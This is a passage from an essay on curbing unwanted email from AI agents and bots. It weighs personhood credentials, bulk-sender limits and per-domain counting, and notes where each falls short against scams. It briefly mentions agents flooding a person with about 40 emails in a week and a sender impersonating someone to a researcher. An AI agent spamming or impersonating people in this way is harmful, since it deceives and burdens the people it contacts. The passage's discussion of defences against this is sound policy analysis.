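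This is a large part of the case for personhood credentials. If people could prove they were human, a site could restrict everyone else. Adler and colleagues see the credentials as a better option than CAPTCHAs, which capable AI can solve, and identity checks, which reveal too much. Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* links to a company post that also favours anonymous credentials, because AI assistants and privacy tools are making traditional bot detection harder. Requiring a credential seems reasonable for opening a forum account or taking a paid survey, where each person should have only one place. It would be a serious drawback for an open contact form or ordinary email, because it could shut out a stranger who may have something important to say.

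Another option is to limit what any sender may do. Google and Yahoo have done this for bulk email since February 2024. Bulk senders must authenticate their domains, offer an easy way to unsubscribe from marketing emails, and keep the share of emails that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. The rules apply equally to an agent, a scheduled script and a team of salespeople. This seems the best approach for most unwanted email, because the harm comes from the number of messages, and an innocent person who exceeds a limit has to slow down but isn't accused of anything.

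Limits still need some form of identity. Suppose a mailbox accepts only one email from a stranger until its owner replies. The homeowner would receive Laura Bennett's first email but none of the three follow-ups. But if each of the 40 or so emails Jeff Sebo received from iLands in a week came from a different agent, most would still have reached him. To block them, the mailbox would have to count emails per platform, and a domain signature makes this possible without anyone deciding whether an AI wrote them. An operator could switch to new domains, so mail providers also need to limit how many emails unfamiliar domains can send at first, which would restrict honest new businesses too.

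Volume limits don't help against a single convincing lie. The false David Epstein sent Poldrack only four emails in three days, and a romance scam can be one long conversation that the victim is glad to continue. In such cases the recipient needs to know who is writing. A person who meets a new friend online could ask for a personhood credential, but a scammer can borrow one, and the credential would not show whether the friend's name or affection was real.
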